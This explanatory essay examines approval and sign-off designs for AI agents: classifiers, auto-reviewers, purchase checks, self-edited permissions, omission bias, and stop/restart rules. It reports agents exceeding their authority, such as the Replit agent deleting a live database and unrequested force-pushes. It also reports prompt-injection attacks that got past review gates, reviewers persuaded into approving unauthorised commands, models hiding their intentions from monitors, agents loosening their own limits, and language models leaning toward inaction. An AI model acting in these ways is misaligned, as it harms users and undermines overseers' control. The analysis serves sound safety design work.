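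Their evidence is that none of the 21 agent products they surveyed up to April 2026 used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Auto mode does nearly the same thing, so the argument from industry practice no longer holds. The argument about missing information still holds, but it supports asking the user only when the answer is unclear, not before every command.

Delegation makes consent harder to judge. When a coding agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the second agent treats the first one's instructions as the user's. A deletion the user never mentioned can then look like a direct order. Auto mode therefore checks the delegated task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It also checks the second agent's actions when that agent returns its work, in case something it read has hijacked it.

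### Deny and continue

When auto mode blocks a command, the agent keeps working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the decision. In the example, it could delete only the branches on the programmer's own computer, or ask which ones the programmer meant. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". A mistaken block does little harm under this approach, since the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

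After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, the software ends the session.

These limits would not work well with the first stage alone. If it needlessly blocked 8.5% of calls, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 calls. With the second stage reducing that rate to 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. The second stage therefore also lets an agent work longer without interruption.

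The limits matter because continuing gives an agent more chances to do harm. If an agent attempts three different overreaching actions and the classifier independently misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one goes through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The misses may not be independent, since a vague request that causes one miss may cause another.

### Harm in flagged sessions

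For its August announcement, Anthropic compared sessions in auto mode with sessions in which users approved actions themselves. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, would score 7.

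Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have had riskier projects, which would explain part of the difference. The difference might also reflect how often sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 100 auto mode sessions but only one in 300 manual ones, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. If the unflagged sessions were harmless, serious harm would then occur in 0.024% of all auto mode sessions and 0.021% of all manual ones, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each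 mode.

The grading may also favour auto mode. The grading model had to decide whether a user had asked for a harmful action, which is the judgement the classifier most often gets wrong. If both models took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, the classifier would let the action through and the grader would not count it. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session had used could check for this.

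Anthropic sells the product and produced the figures itself, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Its controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers also favoured auto mode, and it avoided the problem of users choosing their own mode.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% in a second round. That round included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond known examples.

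### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on where an action takes place. It works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, normally without internet access. Codex can act inside the sandbox without approval, but it has to ask before doing anything outside it, such as downloading a file.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a separate AI agent answers these requests instead of the user. The agent looks for much the same dangers as Claude Code's classifier, including leaks, searches for passwords, weakened security and irreversible damage. Switching to this mode doesn't change the sandbox, so Codex still needs approval for the same actions as before.

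*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask, so the user had to answer three requests instead of 720.

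The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases of overreach, and the reviewer caught 90.3% of them. The 83% for auto mode is lower, but Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, so the two tests may not be equally hard.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results. It can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. This context may help the reviewer judge what the user wanted, but also exposes it to persuasion by the agent and instructions planted by an attacker. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead it into approving commands that the user had not authorised.

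Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 attacks with planted instructions ten times each on each of several models. None of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of this difference seems to come from the models rather than the gates. With no gate, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against recent Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

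Codex also continues after a denial, but stops after three in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. If the user disagrees with a denial, they can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can still refuse. This handles consent more carefully than relying on a general "yes" from earlier in the conversation, because the user has seen the specific command and the approval doesn't extend to similar ones.

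However, the reviewer never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox, so a harmful edit to a permitted folder gets no review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, and they recommend other kinds of monitoring for that.

### When a dot wants to buy something

OpenAI's consumer agents, called dots, work continuously in the background. Each has its own computer and access to the apps its user connects. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user chooses what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

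A person still has to approve purchases. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The scan makes the approval harder to fake, because an agent that controls a computer could click an "approve" button but can't supply a fingerprint.

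The approval requirement also covers steps that could save the user money. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts a refund request only once the user approves. The refund would presumably benefit the user, so a rule that required approval only for harmful steps would let the dot request it without asking.

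OpenAI's settings for connected apps similarly distinguish reading from acting. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options to ask before everything, to read freely but ask before changes, and to take low-risk actions without asking. The last resembles the policy for Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. The *Operator System Card* says OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator's safeguards, which included explicit confirmation, covered payments, emails and the deletion of calendar events.

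It makes sense to have a person review purchases and a model review shell commands. Purchases are much rarer, so reviewing them is less tiring. The buyer also knows what she wants, like the user in Horvitz's model, and can tell at a glance whether the shoes are right, whereas a programmer may not know what a long command will do. OpenAI nevertheless expects users to delegate more of their shopping over time, and each purchase made without approval will depend on how well the dot has interpreted an earlier instruction. Most of auto mode's misses come from errors in this same judgement about what the user has consented to.

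### Changing the agent's own limits

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that contains its own permissions. A sensible rule is to let it tighten its limits freely but require sign-off before it loosens them. A change needs approval if it would let the agent take any action alone that it couldn't take alone before. The agent may therefore give up its access to a database without approval, but it needs approval to exchange access to one folder for access to another, because it didn't already have access to the second folder.

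The asymmetry exists because wrongly loosening an agent's limits can hide later mistakes. If an agent wrongly blocks itself from a folder, its work stalls and the user finds out, but if it wrongly allows itself to run any command, the next harmful command runs without a check. An attacker who hijacks the agent would also try to loosen its limits first.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states the rule in this general form, but parts of both products follow it. Anthropic's auto mode blocks agents from editing their own permissions or turning off logs. OpenAI's Codex applies a related idea to commands joined in one line. If one of the user's rules allows the first command and another forbids the second, Codex follows the stricter rule. *L3M* treats tool makers' claims about reversibility in the same way.

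The rule does not stop users from loosening the limits themselves, and they often do. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

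Wang and colleagues found the same drift toward wider permissions in a survey of 21 products. Each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and only two of the products let users narrow them again. They connect this to a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database after being given access to far more than its task required. Approvals that expire would help, such as the one Codex gives for a single retry of a denied action.

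An agent can also cause harm by tightening its own permissions. If it gives up its ability to send alerts, its user may no longer hear about problems, and if it stops itself from writing to a backup drive, the company may be left without a backup. The rule should therefore treat logs, alerts and backups as safeguards and require approval before an agent switches them off, even when doing so reduces what the agent can do.

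An agent that tightens its own limits can't loosen them again without help. If it gives up access to the live database while it tests a risky change, someone has to give the access back before it can finish the job. The agent can avoid this by setting the restriction to expire at a fixed time. The expiry needs no new approval because it only restores access that a person already granted.

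## Whether acting needs more permission than refraining

Most permission systems require approval for some actions but never for inaction. Part of the reason is technical, since an agent that refrains makes no request that the system could pause for approval. The arrangement also fits a widespread feeling that causing harm is worse than letting it happen.

### How people judge acts and omissions

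Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting, or to prefer inaction whatever its outcome. Ritov and Baron (1990) found it in hypothetical decisions about vaccination. In one experiment, participants imagined that flu would kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. They gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Most answered well below 9 in 10,000. Their average was about 5, and some would accept no risk. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, leaving the child with the higher flu risk of 10 in 10,000.

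Connolly and Reb dispute this reading in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*. Critics of the vaccination studies object that asking people whether they would vaccinate is more natural than asking what exact death rate they would tolerate, and that firm beliefs about vaccines may drive the answers.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used simpler stories. In one, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet when the opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated keeping quiet as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as more immoral. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or withholds what she saw, and 39 students (68%) rated withholding as less bad than lying. Some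 of those who saw no difference said the witness had a duty to report the truth.

The students saw all the endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. Harmful acts were still rated as more immoral than harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the act would give a harsher rating than a random person who read about the omission about 63% of the time. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found a similar effect of 0.45 (plausible range 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions.

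Spranca and colleagues also found this gap between judging and deciding. They asked 48 people to rate two options for a patient with an infection. Doing nothing carried a 20% chance of brain damage and treatment a 15% chance, and in other versions the researchers swapped the figures. On average, participants rated treatment 16 points lower than doing nothing on a scale from −100 to 100. But they preferred doing nothing when it was the more dangerous option in only 19 of 144 comparisons, and treatment when it was the more dangerous option in 3 of 144. A reviewer who sees the risk of refusing next to the risk of approving may therefore show little of the bias, but most approval prompts display only the proposed act.

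There are also good reasons to treat omissions more leniently in ordinary life. Spranca and colleagues note that people often fail to act because they don't know anything is wrong, and that harmful acts usually involve more effort and malice than harmful omissions. These reasons apply less well to an AI agent whose records show that it considered sending a warning and decided not to.

### Is doing harm worse than allowing it?

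If doing harm is worse than allowing it, some of these people aren't biased. Spranca and colleagues call the preference a bias because they assume that acts and omissions with the same intentions and results are morally equal. Philosophers disagree about that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the dispute.

Philippa Foot argued that a person does harm by starting the chain of events that leads to it, or by keeping that chain going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by failing to stop the chain or by removing an obstacle in its way. Doing harm violates the victim's right not to suffer interference, while allowing it violates at most a right to help, which is usually weaker. This explains why a judge may not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot that will kill five people. But in a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson devised, a runaway trolley is heading for five people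 and a bystander can divert it towards one. Many people think the bystander may do so, although that means killing one person instead of allowing five to die.

Frances Kamm considers a trolley case with five people on each track. If killing and letting die were equally bad, it would make no difference whether the bystander diverted the trolley, but diverting it seems plainly wrong. So the difference between doing harm and allowing it may matter morally, even if saving enough lives can outweigh that difference.

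*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) gives a deeper reason for the difference. Quinn argues that if others could injure a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person lost, the person's body would in effect belong to the community. On this view, people have a real say over their own bodies only if their right not to be harmed can override the greater needs of others. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that the argument doesn't explain why the right not to be harmed, in particular, should have this priority. Society could also give people some protected say by giving priority to their rights over the upper half of their bodies, but that choice would be arbitrary.

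Woollard defends Foot's account as promising but incomplete, and tries to complete it. Woollard argues that when a person does harm, an unbroken chain runs from that person's behaviour to something that belongs to the victim. A duty to prevent harm imposes on people differently, by requiring them to use their own bodies or belongings for someone else. People need protection from both kinds of imposition to own anything fully.

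Jonathan Bennett thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm was morally irrelevant. On his account, a person does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would not. Covering a slug in salt is doing harm, because the slug would have survived almost anything else the person did, while leaving a slug in the path of a car is allowing harm, because it would have died whatever the person did, short of moving it. The number of alternatives seems to have no moral importance, and Bennett suggested that people care about the distinction because harm they allow is usually harder to avoid.

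The best reply is that Bennett's analysis may not capture the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In one of Quinn's examples, if Henry stays completely still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a fatal explosion. Any movement will prevent it. Bennett's count implies that Henry does harm by staying still, since nearly everything else he could do would prevent the explosion, but most people would say that he merely allows the harm.

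Shelly Kagan criticised attempts to define the distinction by what would have happened otherwise. If people count as doing harm whenever they could have prevented it by reacting differently, the distinction disappears, because someone who watches a swimmer drown could have reacted differently too. Critics such as Kagan and Bennett conclude that no definition can both match people's intuitions and have moral importance. Woollard tries to give one that does both. Colombo defends the distinction more modestly, as a rule of thumb that is useful in standard cases but less reliable in strange ones.

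James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who finds the cousin already drowning and watches, and argued that they behave equally badly. Quinn replied that an unjustified police search can be at least as bad as a break-in by a neighbour, although the police need much less justification to enter. Two wrongs can therefore deserve equal blame even if one is harder to justify beforehand. Sign-off rules concern justification beforehand, so a company could reasonably require more justification for harmful acts than for harmful neglect, while blaming its staff equally for both.

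The arguments apply only partly to machines. Kamm suggests that reasons based on the victim's moral status apply whether a person or a machine does the harm, but that reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. This would weaken the case for a freedom to refrain but not the case against harmful acts. A person may refuse to spend every evening helping strangers because they have their own life to live, but an AI claims agent doesn't have that reason. The fund may still have reasons not to help, because its money and staff time are limited.

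Mogensen and MacAskill argue that a strong rule against doing harm would require people to do as little as possible, because any act might have harmful effects in the distant future that nobody can foresee. Charlotte Unruh replies that an act needs more justification than refraining only if it increases someone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. On her view, the distinction between acting and refraining doesn't justify requiring human sign-off for acts that put nobody at greater risk, such as saving a draft letter.

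### What language models do with the same dilemmas

Language models might share the human preference for inaction because they learned from human writing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The researchers gave 13 dilemmas to 285 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did, even when acting would help more people. The pattern persisted in a study with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in another with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

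The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call. Answering "no" to both means staying on the call in the first case and leaving it in the second, though only the wording differs.

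Training seems to be partly responsible. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that its maker had tuned to be a chatbot showed strong biases of both kinds, but the version without that tuning and one that researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. A developer could therefore strengthen or weaken the preference for inaction without intending to.

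In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 218 pairs of stories. The two stories in each pair have the same two possible outcomes, but a different one happens by default. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the action version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, so the deer stays in pain if the driver does nothing. In the omission version, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, so its suffering ends if the driver does nothing.

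| Tell the friend to proceed? | Stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in one version, dies quickly in the other | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in one version, suffers in the other | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Consistent |

A model that always chooses to spare the deer further pain has to act in one version and refrain in the other. The test counts omission bias only when a model chooses inaction in both, so it doesn't penalise a model for answers that oppose killing the deer.

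Across eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks best on omission bias alone, but it chose action in both versions of 22.7% of the pairs. It gave consistent answers in 71% of pairs, compared with 84% for Llama 3.1 70B.

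These rates probably overstate how often the bias occurs in general. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 pairs from five philosophical viewpoints and kept those in which at least two viewpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average omission bias was 30% on the kept pairs but about 17% on a random sample of all the pairs. Most of the tested models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. Lee and colleagues added five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17.9%) and Grok 4.3 (11.9%), but even Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old.

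Another weakness of the test is that "no" always means inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to have omission bias. Cheung and colleagues had already found such a tendency. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten more recent models, varying the wording, the order of the answers and their labels separately. The largest apparent biases towards yes or no came almost entirely from the answer words and their positions. Several of the newest models showed the reverse pattern. They appeared to have little bias when the question was simply flipped, but this hid a tendency to favour one verdict. Huang didn't test omission bias directly, but the results suggest that some of what Lee and colleagues measured may be a tendency to answer "no".

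Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the models. The table gives averages for the eight original models.

| Prompt | Inaction in both | Action in both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against a first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
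| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced omission bias by 16 percentage points, but about half of that reduction became action bias. Stating a principle first lowered omission bias in six of the eight models, but in Llama 3.1 8B omission bias rose from 49% to 90%. Prompts that asked for a tentative answer before further reasoning made the bias worse, perhaps because the models then justified their first answers.

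Imagining the reversed default did the most damage, even though it is the obvious remedy. A fund could instead check its agent by asking it in one conversation whether to renew a claimant's benefit, and in a separate conversation whether to cancel a renewal that will otherwise go out tomorrow. If the agent answered "no" to both, the software would send the case to a person.

If agents do lean towards inaction, requiring sign-off only for actions makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 claimants are entitled to a renewal and the agent wrongly fails to propose renewal for 20 of them. The reviewer never sees those 20 cases. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the other 80, four more claimants lose their renewals, making 24 in total, compared with 20 without sign-off.

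But moral dilemmas that force a yes or no differ greatly from an agent's daily work. The errors that Anthropic collected from its coding agents show the opposite tendency, doing more than the user wanted. That record is also biased, because an unwanted deletion leaves a trace, unlike a warning the agent never sent. Neither kind of evidence shows whether a particular agent does too much or too little in a particular job, so an organisation has to measure its own agent's omissions as well as its actions.

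### Why acts are easier to gate

There is a practical case for requiring sign-off only for acts, even if acting is morally no worse than refraining. An agent acts through a limited set of tools, so its owner can list what it might do and decide which items need approval. Each tool use leaves a record with the time and the agent's name, so if something goes wrong, the owner can usually find the act that caused it.

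Omissions have none of these advantages. While the claims agent pays one claim, it is failing to answer every other letter, check every other account and telephone every other claimant. On Bennett's account, this is because there are far more ways of not doing something than of doing it. Omissions are also hard to attribute. If three agents could each have noticed a duplicate payment and none did, no one can tell from the records which of them should have.

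Assigning duties limits which omissions need approval. If a houseplant dies because nobody watered it, only the person who agreed to look after it has neglected it. An organisation can likewise ignore almost all of an agent's omissions and keep a register of its duties, with a deadline for each and the evidence that would prove it was done. The agent then needs approval to leave a listed duty undone.

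| Omission | Where the duty comes from | How the software can notice | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A renewal not sent | A date in the claimant's file | The date is near and no renewal has gone out | Letting the benefit lapse |
| A task abandoned halfway | Steps the agent has already taken | The agent tries to finish with steps still open | Leaving the task in its present state |
| An alarm not raised | A rule about what to report | A separate program checks the same data | Not reporting the event |

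This need not overwhelm the reviewer. Suppose the fund's 20,000 monthly claims each carry three dated duties, such as answering a letter or reviewing a payment, and the agent fulfils 99% of them without help. The remaining 1% would produce 600 requests a month, which one person could handle if they can carefully read 800 files in that time. If the agent fulfilled only 95%, it would send 3,000 requests, and the fund would do better to fix the agent than to hire reviewers.

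The renewal is the easiest case because its date is known in advance, and the alarm is the hardest because an agent that misses a sign of fraud has no decision to submit for approval. The software can require sign-off only when the agent recognises the sign and decides not to report it. For the clearest signs, such as one bank account receiving money for ten claimants, the fund could have a simple program send the alert automatically. An agent would then have to act to suppress the alert, and the usual sign-off rule for actions would apply.

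The same change of default works for renewals. If benefits continue until someone ends them, nobody can end one by neglect. But as the deer example shows, reversing a default only replaces one risk with another. A benefit that continues automatically may keep going to someone who no longer qualifies. The fund should choose the default under which inaction leads to the less harmful mistake, and the right choice depends on the benefit.

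### Tasks abandoned halfway

Stopping in the middle of a task can be harmful even though it looks like refraining, because the agent's earlier steps may have created the danger. Suppose the claims agent is moving a claimant's weekly payments to a new system. It cancels the old payments, hits an error and stops. The claimant now receives nothing, although after the cancellation the agent only failed to act.

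Jeff McMahan discusses a similar case, in which a firefighter places a net under a person jumping from a burning building and an enemy takes it away. The enemy kills the jumper, even though the fall does the physical damage. McMahan thinks that withdrawing protection counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and if the protection either still needed that person's effort or hadn't yet begun to work. Stopping the old payments fails this test because the fund, not the agent, set them up, and they would have continued without the agent's help. On McMahan's account, the agent has done harm by stopping them, and a rule that treats this as harmless is wrong.

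Another case concerns someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Jason Hanna argues that the poisoner must give the warning even if they could save five strangers from drowning instead. But the poisoner may not run over an innocent person on the way. Failing to prevent harm from one's own earlier act is therefore worse than an ordinary failure to help, but not quite as bad as doing new harm.

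This suggests that an agent should clean up its own half-finished work before starting new jobs, but that the need to clean up doesn't permit it to break other rules. In the example, the agent should restore the old payments if it already has the authority, and otherwise alert a person at once. A simple precaution is to start the new payments before cancelling the old ones, so that an interruption leaves the claimant with a duplicate payment at worst.

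Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also treats acting and refraining differently. Its absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons, limit what Claude may do but don't require it to prevent others from doing the same. Claude can therefore always comply with them by refusing. The document also says that refusing too often has serious downsides, so refusal isn't automatically right.

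Claude may decline a request as a conscientious objector, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic currently ranks human oversight above Claude's ethical judgement and wants people to remain able to stop Claude from acting, because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. The constitution also warns that a model could use refusals as leverage, and asks that objections aim at not taking part rather than at controlling the outcome. A claims agent that thought a set of denials unjust could therefore decline to send them, but it should say so openly. If it left them in the queue without telling anyone, the claimants would wait and no one at the fund would know why.

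The constitution's guidance on irreversible steps is close to the argument from option value. It says that waiting for a person is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. It also says that waiting can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and encourages Claude to find ways to ask a question while continuing with other work. For the payments, the agent would ask before cancelling anything and could prepare the new ones in the meantime.

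### Why anyone may stop and few may restart

On many factory machines, anyone nearby can press the emergency stop, but releasing the button doesn't restart the machine. Someone has to check it and start it deliberately. Organisations can treat an AI agent the same way, by letting many people stop it without permission and requiring approval before it resumes.

This is partly because a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed danger. Suppose five employees can see what the claims agent is doing, and something is seriously wrong on 10 days in every 1,000. Each employee has a 70% chance of noticing the problem on those days and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm on a normal day, and their judgements are independent.

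If only one of the five can stop the agent, the fund misses three of the ten dangers and has about 20 needless stops. If any of the five can stop it, the fund misses almost none of the dangers but has about 95 needless stops. Letting all five stop it is worthwhile if a missed danger does more harm than about 25 needless stops. That is likely if the agent could send thousands of wrong payments in an hour and a stop only delays the correct ones. It is less likely if stopping the agent is itself harmful, as it can be when people depend on it from minute to minute.

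Letting any employee restart the agent would undo most of this protection, because whoever is least worried would have the final say. Suppose one employee correctly stops the agent and any of the other four can restart it. Each of them has a 30% chance of missing the problem, so the chance that at least one thinks the agent is safe and restarts it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

A stop is also evidence that something may be wrong. In the example, the chance of serious trouble is 1% on an ordinary day but about 9.5% once any of the five has stopped the agent, because ten of the 105 stops are justified. A check that would be too burdensome to run every morning may therefore be worthwhile before a restart. The person deciding whether to restart the agent also usually has more time than the person who stopped it, who had to decide while the danger was still growing.

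The agent should not be able to approve its own restart, for the same reason it needs approval to loosen its own limits. It should be free to stop when it suspects it has made a mistake, provided it tells someone and lists the work it has left open. The person who approves the restart needs that list. If the agent stopped on Monday with a set of payments half made and resumes on Wednesday from its old plan, it may pay some claimants twice, and it may already have missed Tuesday's deadlines.

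## What happens when nobody answers

An agent that needs approval may wait a long time, because the reviewer may be asleep, in a meeting or busy with other requests. Every approval requirement therefore needs a default for when nobody answers, either to refuse or to act. When reviewers fall behind, more cases can end by default than by a reviewer's decision.

### Consent and veto

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores the person. MITRE, an American research organisation, reprints a later version of the scale in which silence has opposite effects at levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, the computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

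Cockpit researchers call level 5 "management by consent". Under "management by exception", the automation can start an action without approval, and the pilot must step in to stop it. Airline pilots strongly prefer consent, mainly because it keeps them in control, but they lean towards exception when time is short, the workload is heavy or the task matters little.

Requiring a pilot's consent doesn't ensure that the pilot understands the action. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios under a consent rule. Each scenario contained a conflict, either within an air traffic control instruction or in how the automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the action. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they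 expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, and pilots often don't notice.

A veto rule depends even more on attention. If a distracted pilot doesn't respond, a consent rule blocks the action, but a veto rule lets it through. Olson reports that cockpit automation led pilots to take fewer wrong actions but to fail more often to step in when they should have, partly because people are poor at monitoring a system that usually works.

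### Time limits, cancel windows and other work

The simplest rule is for the agent to wait until someone answers. This prevents unapproved actions, but an agent that starts a night's work at six in the evening may stop at its first question five minutes later. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, lists failing to set a time limit as a common mistake. It recommends that an expired request go to a second reviewer or trigger a safe default. A second reviewer helps only if they aren't busy with the same surge of requests as the first.

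The software can also schedule an action for later and let a person cancel it before it happens. For example, the claims agent could place its letters in an outbox that sends them at 5 pm. This keeps each letter reversible until 5 pm, after which nobody could recall it. The delay is a form of veto, so it protects claimants only if someone checks the outbox in time. A ten-minute window at three in the morning would give almost no protection.

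*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that lets an agent do other work while it waits for approval. The software saves the full details of the request and gives the agent an estimated waiting time. After approval, the software resumes the action with exactly the details that the reviewer saw. This prevents the agent from changing the amount of a payment after approval, but if the claimant has switched banks in the meantime, the payment goes to the old account. The software should therefore check that such details are still correct before it acts, and return the request to the reviewer if they aren't.

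*When Should AI Agents Ask?* shows that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. The agent can also keep searching its records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In simulations with three or four agents sharing one person, a policy that accounted for how the tasks delayed each other had total costs 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for when to ask.

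Waiting can be dangerous for a vehicle, so designers look for a safer place for it to wait. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told a US senator that if its remote staff don't answer, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a product in which agents ask a central policy server, rather than a person, whether they may use a tool. If the server doesn't respond, the software can either refuse the request or let it run and record an alert. The documentation recommends refusal wherever the policy is supposed to block actions, but the default setting lets the request run. Unless the customer changes that setting, a server failure lets through actions that the policy forbids.

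### The price of a queue

Holding every unanswered request can be expensive, depending on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose one reviewer handles an average of ten requests an hour. Requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that most are short and a few are long, and the reviewer takes requests in order without breaks. In the long run, the average time from request to answer, in hours, is

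1 ÷ (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests arriving per hour).

The table also shows what happens if a second, equally fast reviewer shares the queue.

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over an hour | Average time with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.7% | 6.4 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 14% | 7.1 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 37% | 7.5 minutes |
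| 9.5 | 2 hours | 61% | 7.7 minutes |

These times include the six minutes an average review takes. Going from 8 requests an hour to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's work but makes the average answer take four times as long. At 10 requests an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

If the fund set a one-hour time limit, the default would apply to 14% of requests at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one, whatever their merits. This assumes that the reviewer still works through expired requests. Dropping them would shorten the queue and reduce both figures.

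Suppose each hour's delay costs the fund and its claimants $10 per request, and a second reviewer costs $60 an hour. At eight requests an hour, the second reviewer saves about $30 an hour in delay, which is less than the wage. At 9.5 requests an hour, the second reviewer saves about $178. The second reviewer would still be idle about half the time, so a manager who wanted to keep staff busy might cut the post and bring back the two-hour waits.

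*SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, uses the same kind of queue model to argue that an organisation has to consider how many reviewers it employs when deciding which actions need approval. Under its rule, the software must refuse an action if no reviewer can respond while it can still be undone. This is a sensible way to stop a risky deletion, but it assumes that refusing is safe.

### When every car asks at once

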